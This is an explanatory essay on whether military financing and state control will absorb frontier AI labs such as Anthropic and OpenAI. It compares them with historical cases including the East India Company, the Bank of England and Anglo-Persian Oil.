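# Will defense financing absorb frontier AI development into the state?

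## What would it mean for a state to absorb an AI lab?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Businesses and private users pay to use these models to write software and answer questions, and armed forces and intelligence agencies want to use them too. States have long relied on private firms to supply their wars. They took over some of these firms, while others stayed private but came to depend on military orders, and some grew until they no longer depended on the military.

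Absorption is the process by which a state gains control over a private firm's money, decisions or property, and it could happen to AI labs. Ownership is the last stage, and a state can gain considerable control before it buys or seizes anything.

### How the labs pay for themselves

Training a frontier model takes data centers full of specialized chips, and the labs pay for them with money from investors, parent companies, lenders and customers. Google DeepMind draws on its parent, Google. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent and depend more on outside investors. Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). Anthropic raised another $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November,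 according to CBS News's *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, probably in 2027.

Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and also supply its computing, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The borrower can be a separate entity rather than the lab. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, traced about $35 billion of debt to an entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, a chip company, guarantees $29 billion of it.

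Anthropic's biggest customers are other companies, according to Axios's *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The lab's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it has committed to spend nearly $900 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The lab does have ample cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from its prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before the listing. But the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. If growth stalled, a lender or customer as large as the US government would have far more bargaining power over the lab than it has now.

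### Five degrees of absorption

In the loosest tie, the state is an ordinary customer. It buys on much the same terms as everyone else, and the seller would survive losing its business. Electricity is an example. Armies and weapons factories cannot do without it, but the essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* points out that private firms developed and spread the technology, and that the government is only one of its customers, often not the largest.

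A dominant customer buys so much that the seller organizes its business around that customer's needs. For a company that makes only stealth fighters, for example, the main customer is its own government, which also decides which foreign buyers, if any, may have the aircraft. The company therefore hires people who can hold security clearances and designs what the air force asks for. It remains private, and its shareholders still collect the profit.

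A state becomes a lender or shareholder when it provides capital in return for a claim on the firm. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that stake as a possible precedent for AI labs, now that President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in them.

In the fourth degree, the state is a director of use and release, deciding what the firm may do with its product whether or not the state has paid for any of it. For example, the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president require a steel mill to fill the army's order before a carmaker's. For an AI lab, the most important decisions are who may use a model, for what purposes, and when the public gets it.

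At the fifth degree, the state owns the lab. American governments may take almost any private property, including company shares, if they pay the "just compensation" that the Fifth Amendment requires. In the simplest case that Porcaro (2026) gives in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, a company has 100 million shares trading at $2 each, and the government pays $200 million to take them all and gain control. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when Porcaro wrote, but he thinks the government might be able to get control for much less.

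A government does not have to move through these degrees in order. For example, it can direct a company it has never bought anything from, or hold shares in a company it never instructs.

### Four measures

The military share is the part of a lab's revenue that comes from military customers, and it shows roughly how much the lab would suffer if they left. The state's share of capital covers loans and guarantees as well as stock, because whoever guarantees a company's debt has a strong interest in how it is run, as Broadcom now does in Anthropic's case. Neither figure shows who decides how the lab's models are used and released. That depends on who can refuse a use or release and whether anyone can overrule them.

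The last measure is how easily the parties can undo the arrangement, which varies widely even among Anthropic's own contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month on terms that let either side cancel with ninety days' notice, and that it also has a twenty-year lease in Kentucky. A defense contract could resemble either one. A law is harder to escape because a company cannot cancel it by giving notice.

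| Degree | Military share of revenue | State share of capital | Who decides on use and release | How the arrangement ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Small | None | The lab | Either side stops trading |
| Dominant customer | Large | None | The lab on paper, often the buyer in practice | The lab finds other buyers, which may take years |
| Lender or shareholder | Any | Substantial | Depends on votes and loan terms | The lab repays the loan, or the state sells its shares |
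| Director of use and release | Any | Any, including none | The state | The state gives up the power, or a court strikes it down |
| Owner | Any | All or a controlling part | The state | The state sells the lab |

### Control without ownership

A hypothetical lab has no public money in it. Its founders and a few pension funds own all the shares, and all its revenue comes from banks, hospitals and software firms. The army buys nothing from it. A new law then bars companies from releasing any model above a certain level of capability without a permit from a government office, which may refuse, delay, or allow release only to approved users. The lab spends two years and several billion dollars on a model, and the office refuses the permit.

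This lab scores zero on the first two measures. Its owners still bear all the losses, and they can appoint the chief executive and sell the company. But the state makes the decision the business depends on, and the lab cannot end the arrangement by turning down a contract or repaying a loan. In the sense that matters here, the state has absorbed more of this lab than of an arms maker that depends on military orders but can refuse the next one.

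Something close to this happened in June 2026, when the US government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, a model the company had already judged ready for the public. Officials believed users could get around its safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic called the flaws minor and said rival models could find the same things. No permit law existed, and the Cairo Review concluded that labs, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House had improvised the decision together.

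A state could also absorb an AI lab by controlling the supply of chips. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the US president might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept government contracts and to control the distribution of computing resources. If a government project took all the computing power needed for large training runs, private labs could not do them. The companies would keep their owners, but the effect could resemble nationalization, the transfer of a firm or its assets to the state.

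Private company law already separates ownership from control. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights. A trust, also without economic rights, generally elects a majority of the board. Another class of stock has the usual economic rights but no vote, and business partners hold most of it. A treasury that bought only non-voting stock could own a large part of Anthropic without any say in its decisions. Even if it bought every ordinary share, the co-founders would still hold a majority of the general vote and the trust would still generally elect most of the board.

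Soft nationalization means that the state controls a firm's important decisions through contracts, law or finance, while the firm stays privately owned.

### Three forecasts

Three predictions about the American labs have shaped the debate. They differ on how soon the state will gain control, and on whether it will do so through a single project or by accumulating many separate powers. In none of them is the state most likely to simply buy the companies.

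Leopold Aschenbrenner made the earliest and most dramatic of these predictions. He had worked on safety research at OpenAI and released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*, on June 4, 2024, according to Kannegieter (2024) in *AI Timelines and National Security*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, and he expected superintelligence, far beyond human ability, to follow soon after.

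Part of Aschenbrenner's case is that governments react to threats late, and then all at once. In February 2020 hardly anyone in office took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of national income. The response to the atomic bomb was similar. The physicist Enrico Fermi at first got $6,000 for his research. For months in 1941, the American committee in charge ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expected governments to react to AI in the same way once it was automating office work on a large scale and someone had given a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons.

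He also argued that regulating private labs would not be enough. He expected superintelligence to be the most powerful of weapons, and thought it absurd to leave it under the command of a chief executive. He believed that no company could protect its models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence services. He also expected safety decisions to come week by week, on ambiguous evidence, more as they do in a war than in rulemaking. He was not confident that a government project would handle these decisions well, but he thought startups were likely to do worse. He imagined the labs merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He thought literal nationalization was possible but unnecessary, and that the relationship might resemble the US Department of Defense's with Boeing or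 Lockheed Martin.

The idea spread quickly. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", which *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes as one of a growing number of calls for the government to secure AI research. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) included a US national project among their four scenarios for the world's response to advanced AI. They judged such a project unacceptably dangerous, but doubted that the current light-touch approach could last, because they expected governments to step in as AI gained military and economic importance.

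Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, replied to Aschenbrenner in *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024). They accepted that national security worries would draw the state in, but disputed the form its involvement would take. They argued that the AI industry, unlike nuclear physics in 1940, had more than $1 trillion in private money and tens of thousands of workers. Google and Microsoft had integrated their AI work into the rest of their businesses, so a seizure would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Officials would also fear losing the competition that had put American labs ahead. Most importantly, the government could probably get what it wanted more easily by other means.

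Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen groups of policy levers for state control of AI labs, including resident inspectors, security clearances for researchers, approval of large training runs, board seats, and special shares with a veto. Governments would combine these as events required. In one of their invented scenarios, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons in 2029, and Washington responds with clearances, board seats and permits for advanced chips while the labs stay private. The only outright purchase comes in the most extreme scenario, set in 2035, when the state buys a biotech startup whose AI can design targeted viruses. Cheng and Katzke did not say when control would be complete. They also used "soft nationalization" loosely enough to include ordinary contracts and monitoring, and some readers objected that these hardly amount to nationalization.

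The Cairo Review's June 2026 forecast, published after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, holds that soft nationalization has already begun in the United States and will deepen in stages. First the government gains visibility into AI development through testing and reporting. Then it requires its permission for some training runs and releases. After that come classified development, priority claims on computing, and dependence on defense and intelligence customers. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if the government finds these measures inadequate or a crisis occurs.

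Four events could speed up absorption: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a leap in capability that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the labs' models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The government is reluctant to take over the labs because it would inherit their cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products, along with disputes over compensation and constitutional rights. The Cairo Review therefore expects the labs to come to resemble the defense industry, with private owners, classified work, and priority for the government in an emergency. It gives no specific year, but expects the pressures to converge in the late 2020s.

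It expects China to stop short of seizing its labs too, but for a different reason. Beijing can already steer them through licensing, procurement, party channels and the allocation of computing power, and a takeover might drive away the engineers who make the labs worth controlling. Beijing would reserve formal nationalization for a lab that had become indispensable and would not take direction.

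## What did war finance do to private enterprise in early modern Europe?

European rulers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries also depended on suppliers they could not fully control. They hired armies from private commanders, borrowed from merchant bankers, and sold syndicates the right to collect taxes. By the mid-nineteenth century, governments had taken over most of the fighting and tax collection, but they still relied on private firms for food, ships and credit. Historians disagree about how far this takeover went and what caused it.

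### How Britain paid for its wars

England was a minor military power before 1688. Its army had about 15,000 men in the last quarter of the seventeenth century, fewer than in 1475, while France had 120,000 and the Dutch 110,000, according to Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989). Then William of Orange, the Dutch leader, took the English throne and brought the country into his war against Louis XIV of France. The war took 80% of national revenues, according to The Past's *The Nine Years War*, and at its peak Britain had more than 58,000 men in the Low Countries.

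Brewer called the country that emerged a fiscal-military state, meaning one whose taxes, borrowing and administration serve mainly to pay for war. In his account, a war cost far more than taxes brought in, so the government borrowed the difference. To persuade people to lend, Parliament set aside the proceeds of particular taxes to pay the interest. The taxes needed officials to collect them, and because the officials did so dependably, lenders accepted lower interest. Many of the taxes and most of the officials remained in peacetime, so the government could borrow still more for the next war.

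Wars cost enormous sums for the time. A 74-gun warship cost £50,000 in 1780, ten times as much as the largest factory in England, according to figures that *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* (Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues, 2025) quotes from earlier historians. Parliament often said openly that a new tax was for a war. In 1689, for example, it granted the crown duties on imports and exports to fight the French king and subdue Ireland.

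After 1714 the most important tax was the excise, which officials collected from the producers and distributors of goods such as beer. An excise officer went from brewery to brewery measuring the vats, and a supervisor followed to check his figures. By Brewer's count, the service grew from about 1,200 officers in 1690 to about 4,900 in 1783.

Syndicates of private financiers once collected the excise under an arrangement called tax farming, in which they paid the crown a fixed rent and kept whatever they raised above it. The crown replaced them with its own officials in 1683, five years before the great wars with France began. The wars therefore did not cause the takeover, but they gave the government a reason to greatly expand the new service.

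Borrowing grew even faster than the tax service. Instead of taking loans that it had to repay in full after a short time, the government promised to pay interest for many years or indefinitely, and lenders who wanted their money back sold their claims to someone else. Brewer put the national debt at £16.7 million in 1697, £36.2 million at the end of the next war in 1713, £76.1 million in 1748 and £132.6 million in 1763. It stood at £242.9 million after the American War of Independence. In the five major wars of the period, the armed forces accounted for 61% to 74% of public spending.

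*Political Transformations and Public Finances* (2012) shows the same pattern in yearly budgets. English deficits rose in each major war between 1688 and 1815 and fell when it ended, and the government ran small surpluses in peacetime. But it was still paying for past wars. Interest and other debt payments took about half of net government spending in the peacetime years between 1750 and 1820, according to a 1990 review of Brewer's book in The New York Review of Books.

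France fought the same wars with about twice Britain's national income and several times its population. But its kings had granted tax exemptions to provinces and privileged groups in return for their loyalty, so they could not tax much of the country's wealth. Instead, they borrowed at high rates for short terms and sold hereditary offices, whose holders drew salaries for generations. In the reviewer's judgment, this system caused the fiscal collapse that opened the way to the Revolution of 1789.

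Later research shows that the British treasury relied more on overseas trade than Brewer thought. He treated the excise as a tax on goods made at home, but Dal Bó and colleagues used the original ledgers to separate the revenue by commodity and found that the excise also fell on tobacco, foreign spirits and tea, which the East India Company carried from China under a legal monopoly. Goods traded overseas provided around 40% of the revenue from taxes on goods early in the eighteenth century and more than half around 1800, whereas the older figures had shown their share falling to about 30%.

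The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also doubted that the revenue service was as honest as Brewer believed, and pointed to Duncombe Park, the huge country house that its first two receivers-general built. He thought the term "fiscal-military state" was nearly empty, since every state has raised taxes and fought wars. But the term describes something unusual about Britain, where the government replaced private tax collectors with its own staff while depending more and more on private lenders.

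### How war made states, according to Tilly

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared governments to protection rackets. To get the men and money to defeat his neighbors, a ruler had to disarm rivals at home, protect the subjects who paid him, and build offices to count and tax people. The modern state grew as a by-product of these preparations for war. Subjects with money could bargain, and many rulers gave them a say in government in return for taxes.

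In his later book *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly divided the history of European military organization into four phases. The dates are rough and vary between countries.

| Phase | Rough dates | Who fought | Who raised the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrimonialism | Up to the 1400s | Feudal levies, town militias and other customary forces | Rulers took tribute and rents from lands they controlled |
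| Brokerage | 1400 to 1700 | Mercenaries recruited by contractors | Independent financiers lent money and collected taxes |
| Nationalization | 1700 to 1850 | Mass armies and navies, drawn increasingly from the state's own population | State officials |
| Specialization | From about 1850 | Professional forces, separate from the police | Civilian departments, with parliaments influencing military budgets |

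Tilly used "nationalization" to mean that states recruited their own people and brought soldiers and tax collectors into the government's administration. This is broader than transferring a firm to state ownership.

In his account, governments stopped relying on the brokers for two main reasons. The brokers were expensive, and they were dangerous because unpaid mercenaries mutinied or plundered the country they were supposed to defend. Governments also gradually became able to do without them. As more trade passed through markets and more people used money, taxes became easier to collect and loans easier to raise. A government with a steady income could keep its own troops all year, and conscription later gave it far more men than any contractor could finance.

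Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, shows how dangerous a broker could become. In 1625 he offered to raise an army for the Holy Roman Emperor, who could not afford one, and paid for it with loans from a private banker and money extracted from occupied towns. The emperor dismissed him in 1630, when the princes of the empire complained about his power, but had to call him back after Swedish victories. By 1634 Wallenstein was negotiating with the enemy on his own account. The emperor had no other way to enforce their contract, and officers loyal to him killed Wallenstein.

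One of several objections to Tilly's thesis comes from Brewer's account of England. England had national courts by the thirteenth century, and by the fourteenth its parliament claimed the sole right to approve taxes. It then stayed out of most of Europe's great wars between 1453 and 1689. War after 1688 enlarged a state that already had strong central institutions. France fought at least as hard, but its finances collapsed.

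In *Blood and Debt* (2002), Miguel Centeno found a different failure in Latin America. Governments there paid for their nineteenth-century wars largely with foreign loans, customs duties and newly printed money, so they did not have to bargain with wealthy citizens or build offices to tax them. They came out of the wars with debts and weak administrations. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow complained in 2008 that Tilly had neglected religion, which had divided Europe in the Thirty Years War, and asked whether the theory could explain states outside Europe. Tilly himself had warned against applying it to newer countries, where the superpowers often paid for the army.

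The sociologist Anna Leander doubts that war still makes states as it once did. Capital now moves across borders under international rules, and private security companies have taken back some of the work that states once claimed. Together, the objections leave a narrower claim, that war pushes a government to take over its suppliers when it can raise a lasting income at home and already has officials who can do the suppliers' work.

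### The suppliers who stayed private

David Parrott's *The Business of War* (2012) challenged the idea that armies grew because states grew. He argued that the great armies of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries depended on networks of private commanders, merchants and financiers, who recruited, equipped and fed the troops, and often paid them in advance. A colonel put his own money into a regiment and expected to earn it back. In a review excerpted on GWonline, the historian Neil Younger found convincing the argument that private enterprise was present almost everywhere in the period's warfare and filled gaps left by weak states.

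Parrott explains why rulers hired contractors for each campaign in the interview *David Parrott on 'The Business of War'* (Cambridge University Press, 2012). Dockyards, cannon foundries and munitions works were costly to build, and rulers at first thought of war as frequent but short, so contracting was the more flexible choice. A review in Reviews in History supports his view that the supposed alternative, citizen militias, rarely did well, at least when they had to attack, and that mercenaries were often essential.

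The same review notes that Parrott's chapters on how the business worked deal almost entirely with the Thirty Years War (1618–1648). That war falls within Tilly's phase of brokerage, so the two historians differ less about when private armies flourished than about how to judge them. Tilly saw them as an expedient that rulers dropped once they could, while Parrott saw a system that worked and that influenced the state armies that followed. British officers, for example, continued to buy commissions until 1871.

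Brewer explained how governments raised money for war. Later historians of the eighteenth century have studied how governments spent it, and they describe a contractor state, which buys military goods and services from private suppliers and grows by managing them. *Sustaining the Fleet* (2010), by Roger Knight and Martin Wilcox, examines how the British navy fed its crews. The navy's Victualling Board baked biscuit and packed meat in its own yards, but it bought most of its supplies from merchants and relied on contractors to provision ships in distant ports. Officials invited competing bids, inspected deliveries, and could give the next contract to someone else. The merchants mostly performed well, and the navy could stay at sea for longer.

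H. V. Bowen and other historians found the same pattern across British military supply. In Spain, Rafael Torres Sánchez found that the crown kept using private suppliers through the eighteenth century, though it often preferred a few privileged firms to open competition. Writing specifications, checking quality and paying on time all required competent officials, so a stronger administration could manage more contractors. Contracting was therefore not simply a sign that either state was too weak to do the work itself.

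Tilly and the contractor-state historians are partly describing different businesses. Governments had their own officials take over commanding troops and collecting taxes because private commanders and tax farmers held power over other people. They had less reason to take over the supply of biscuit, because the merchants who sold it had no such power and were numerous.

### The East India Company

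The English East India Company was a trading firm that also governed people, and the British state took 85 years to absorb it. Queen Elizabeth I granted its charter in 1600. Later charters let it raise its own forces, make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, and mint money. Historians call a chartered company with powers of government, including armies and taxation, a company-state. The company conquered Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 it won from the Mughal emperor the right to collect the province's taxes. In 1769 its former governor Robert Clive told Parliament that the company had an army of 50,000 men and ruled a country larger than France and Spain together.

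*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava 2022) studies how the Company understood its own authority. It counts how often the Company's sovereign rights came up as an item of business in all 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Discussion peaked around peace negotiations and tax disputes, and was highest in 1773. The directors' wording also changed. In 1698 they defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company, but by 1772 they spoke only of rights, as if their powers no longer depended on a grant from anyone.

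The state first asked for money. The directors insisted that the public had no claim on Bengal's taxes, but in 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year. Within three years it could not pay. Corruption and wars had drained its finances, and Dutch smugglers had taken its tea trade in America.

The prime minister, Lord North, audited the Company in 1772 and offered a rescue of about £1.5 million in return for a new governor-general in India. The Company had borrowed from the government before without such oversight. Parliament resolved in 1773 that the Company's military and civil powers belonged by right to the state. The directors said they would rather refuse the money than accept the terms. They fought hardest over appointments. A letter and its reply took ten months between London and Calcutta, so whoever chose the officials in India effectively chose who could start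 a war.

The Regulating Act of 1773 was a compromise. It made Warren Hastings governor-general and required the East India Company's directors to send ministers copies of their correspondence about Indian government and revenue, but the Company kept its territory and trading monopoly. According to Srivastava, Lord North avoided the question of who owned Bengal, and left the monopoly alone because it was the main channel through which Indian wealth reached Britain.

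This first attempt at control did not work well. When Parliament called for Hastings's removal in 1782, the directors agreed, then reversed themselves two months later because he was fighting a war that had started to go better. Pitt's India Act of 1784 therefore went further, setting up six government commissioners to supervise the Company's rule in India and forbidding the Company to pursue schemes of conquest. Hastings continued to wage wars of his own choosing. The politician Edmund Burke, who had once defended the Company's charter but now called the Company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", led Hastings's impeachment. The trial ran from 1788 to 1795 and ended in acquittal, but it publicly established that the Company had to answer to Parliament.

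Srivastava argues that the Company's claim to rule in its own right provoked the state as much as its misgovernment did. The records support her account of what the directors came to claim, but they are weaker evidence of what moved Parliament, because the directors talked most about sovereignty in the same year that ministers were attaching conditions to a rescue. The Company's bankruptcy gave the government a chance to intervene, whatever its members thought about sovereignty.

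Three later acts completed the takeover:

- In 1813 Parliament opened most trade with India to other British merchants, left the Company its monopoly of tea and the China trade, and declared that the Crown was sovereign over its Indian territories.
- In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's trading altogether and kept it on to administer India. Shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year.
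- In 1858, after a rebellion that began among the Company's own Indian soldiers, Parliament transferred its government and its armies to the Crown. The Company itself lasted until 1874.

Indian taxes paid for the guaranteed dividend, so the British treasury took over one of the largest businesses in the world at little cost. In terms of the five degrees of absorption, the state lent to the Company with conditions in 1773, directed its decisions from 1784, and became its owner only in 1858. By then the Company had not traded for 25 years and had little left for the state to take except its offices and soldiers.

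### The Bank of England

The Bank of England grew out of the same war finance, but the state did not take it over until 1946. In 1694 a group of investors lent the government £1.2 million at 8% interest for the war against France, and in return received a charter to run a bank. The Bank then handled much of the government's long-term borrowing, and Parliament renewed its charter from time to time in exchange for more loans.

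Lenders had good reason to want the protection of an institution like this. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying the London goldsmiths who had lent him money, and they had no effective way to make him pay. After 1688, taxes approved by Parliament backed the government's debt, and many people with political influence owned some of it. A government that cheated them would have found it hard to borrow for the next war.

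This dependence affected decisions about war and peace. Walpole in the 1730s, Pelham in the 1740s and the younger Pitt in the 1780s all tried to avoid war because they feared that investors would eventually stop lending, according to The New York Review of Books. A private creditor had gained some influence over the state, but Parliament could limit it by refusing to renew the Bank's charter. In 1797, with a French invasion threatening and gold draining away, the government made the Bank break its most basic promise to customers by ordering it to stop exchanging its notes for gold. The order stayed in force until 1821, although shareholders still owned the Bank.

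Like the Bank of England, the East India Company had lent to the state, more than £4 million by the middle of the eighteenth century, but the state still took it over. The government wanted the Company's tax revenue from Bengal, which its own officials could collect. It wanted the Bank because other people were willing to lend through it, and seizing the Bank would have made them less willing.

### When absorption became likely

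The work of the historians named here suggests five conditions that made a state more likely to absorb a private supplier, though none of these historians offers a general law. First, the supplier earned a large share of its revenue from military work. Second, the state had few substitutes for the supplier. Third, the supplier could refuse the state's orders or use force itself. Fourth, the supplier failed financially. Fifth, the state could pay for the work and administer it.

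| Condition | Mercenary commanders | Navy food contractors | East India Company | Bank of England to 1815 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High military share | Yes | Varied; many had civilian trade | No; it lived on trade and taxes | Yes, through war loans |
| Few substitutes | Yes, until states had standing armies | No | Yes, in Bengal | Yes |
| Could refuse or use force | Both | Could decline a contract | Both | Could refuse to lend |
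| Financial failure | Common | Others replaced a failed firm | Yes, in the early 1770s | No, though it suspended gold payments |
| State could pay and administer | Only later | Partly | Increasingly, using the Company's own staff | It could pay, but would have hurt its own credit |
| Outcome | States replaced them | Stayed private | Absorbed by 1858 | Stayed private |

The military share of an enterprise's business is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it stayed private. The Bank had a high share and stayed private, while the Company earned its money from trade and taxes and lost everything. The share still mattered for a mercenary commander, who had nowhere else to sell his regiment once his ruler could raise troops directly. A merchant who lost a navy contract might have a bad year, but he could still sell to his other customers.

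Rulers were much less willing to tolerate private control of armed force than a contractor who turned down an order. Wallenstein and the East India Company could make war and peace without permission. Financial failure affected when the state intervened. Parliament had argued for years about who owned Bengal, but it imposed a governor-general only when the Company needed cash.

A state that could not do the work itself had to leave it to private suppliers, even ones it distrusted. The emperor recalled Wallenstein because he had no other army. Britain could replace its tax farmers in 1683 because it had officials able to do their job, and it could govern India in 1858 because it kept the Company's administrators. But a capable state still needs a reason to take over a private firm, since the contractor-state research suggests that it may prefer to supervise the firm without owning it.

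### Where the comparison with AI labs is weak

These conditions come from a handful of cases with known outcomes, so they were partly bound to fit them. The twentieth-century takeovers are a fairer test. A frontier lab also differs greatly from any of these firms.

AI labs have no soldiers or territory. They can refuse a government's request, but they cannot levy taxes or sign a peace treaty, so the strongest motive for taking over private armies does not apply to them. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies that this will change. If superintelligence becomes the most powerful weapon, as he expects, a lab that controls it would be closer to the East India Company, which had its own army, than to a merchant who supplied biscuit.

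A government could also lose more of a lab's value by seizing it. When Britain took over Bengal from the East India Company in 1858, it kept the land and most of the officials. An AI researcher can resign and join another company, perhaps abroad, and a model soon falls behind its rivals if nobody trains a successor. Investors might also hesitate to finance the remaining private labs. In these respects a lab resembles the Bank, whose usefulness depended on people who could take their money elsewhere.

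The state is also different. Early modern governments struggled to raise enough money and to find honest officials. The US government has an enormous tax system and can borrow far more than Pitt could, but it has few people who know how to train a frontier model. If it paid for that work at all, it could do so only through the people who already do it, as the emperor did with Wallenstein.

The other great change is the speed of communication. The directors in London had to wait ten months to learn whether Hastings had obeyed an order, and much of the Company's independence came from that delay. Officials in Washington can telephone a lab and have an answer within the hour, which makes it much easier to control a firm without owning it. Speed does not help them judge the answer, though. After the 1784 act, the directors admitted that they could not tell what many of the posts in India were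 worth, and left Hastings to decide which ones to cut. An official who needs the lab's own engineers to assess a model's dangers has a similar problem.

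## Which industries has military need brought under state ownership?

By the twentieth century, governments could raise the money to take over businesses and find people to run them. Britain bought control of an oil company in 1914. The United States took over its railroads, telephones, telegraphs and radio stations during the First World War, and in 1946 it made nuclear material a state monopoly. Private investors had built all of these industries except the nuclear one, which was also the only one that the state kept entirely for itself in peacetime.

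| Industry | Military need | Who had paid for it | Legal act | What the state controlled | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian Oil | Cheap, reliable fuel for the navy | Private investors | Share purchase, approved by Parliament in 1914 | 51% of the shares and a veto on the board | The state sold its last shares in 1987 |
| US railroads | An end to the jams that held up war supplies | Private investors | Presidential order of December 1917, then the Federal Control Act of 1918 | All operations | Return in March 1920 |
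| US telephones and telegraphs | Secure, uninterrupted service | Private investors | Joint resolution of July 1918 | Operations and rates | Return in August 1919 |
| US radio | Naval communications | Private companies, including a British subsidiary | Radio Act of 1912 | Long-distance stations; most others closed | Return after the war, then sale of the British-owned company to an American one |
| US atomic energy | The bomb | The state | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Fissile material and the plants that made it | Private power plants from 1954, private ownership of the material from 1964 |

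### Anglo-Persian Oil

Before the First World War, the British navy was switching from coal to oil, which let its ships go faster and farther and refuel at sea. Its yearly oil consumption rose from 1,200 tons in 1902 to 277,850 tons in 1912 (Henry 2021, *Petroleum, Politics, and Persuasion*). Warships built to burn only oil could not go back to coal, so the navy had to pay what sellers asked, and the price more than doubled within a few years. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told the Commons in June 1914 that oil was "a problem of peace and a problem of price", because in wartime a country will buy a vital supply whatever it costs (Hansard 1914, the official record of Parliament's debates).

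The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, held the rights to the oil under three-quarters of Persia, now Iran. William Knox D'Arcy had obtained them from the shah in 1901, and the Burmah Oil Company had backed him. But the refinery opened three years late and development cost more than twice the forecast. By 1913 Anglo-Persian could not pay its creditors, and its much larger rival Royal Dutch Shell was offering to buy it.

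Anglo-Persian's chairman, Charles Greenway, used Shell's offer to get help from the government. He told officials that Shell was 60% Dutch and that Germany could put pressure on the Netherlands, which convinced the Foreign Office. The navy was indifferent at first, and the Treasury objected to committing the government for twenty years to "so speculative a business". Churchill then sent an admiral and two oil experts to Persia, and their favorable report helped him win over Parliament.

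Henry concludes that the company's need for money started the process and that the navy's need for fuel was used to justify it. Churchill's speech partly supports her. He admitted that losing the Persian field would make the navy pay more for oil but not leave it short. But he also said the government had been trying for many years to keep Anglo-Persian out of Shell's hands, so Greenway was appealing to an interest officials already had.

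Under the agreement of May 20, 1914, the British government put £2.2 million into the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, £2 million of it for ordinary shares. This brought the company's total capital to £4.8 million, according to The Spectator (1914), and gave the state 51% of the shares. The company was to spend the £2 million on wells, pipelines and other plant, and none of it went to existing shareholders. In return, the company promised the navy six million tons of oil over twenty years, a little less than half of what the navy needed. The Commons approved the plan in June by 254 votes to 18, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, and Britain was at war within weeks.

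Churchill also explained why the state had bought shares in the company instead of just buying its oil. Officials had started by negotiating a long supply contract, but they realized that it would make Anglo-Persian far more valuable, and they wanted the state to share in that gain. As the main shareholder, the Treasury would also get back in profits whatever the navy overpaid for oil. And the navy could bargain harder with Shell if it had another source. The same reasoning could apply to a defense contract large enough to raise an AI lab's value.

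The government could appoint two directors with a veto over any decision of the board. In a letter to the company, the Treasury said that it would use the veto only on matters of general policy, and gave four examples:

- activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the company or a change in its status
- new drilling sites and similar developments
- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually long contracts that might endanger the navy's supply

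The Treasury promised to interfere in ordinary business no more than these aims required, but it refused to make the promise binding. The letter stayed unpublished until 1929, when critics wanted the government to make the company cut its petrol prices. The prime minister then released it to show how the government had said it would use its veto (Hansard, 1929).

The state kept its majority stake in BP for more than sixty years. It reduced its holding to 51% in 1977 under a package agreed with the International Monetary Fund (Hansard, 1977), and to about 46% two years later (Hansard, 1979). It sold the rest in 1987. The government kept no special share, and BP had always operated as a private business, according to a Treasury memo in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. In 1988 a minister told the Commons that BP "has always been in the private sector" (Hansard, 1988), which is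 an odd description of a company that had been majority state-owned but is consistent with how rarely the state meant to use its power.

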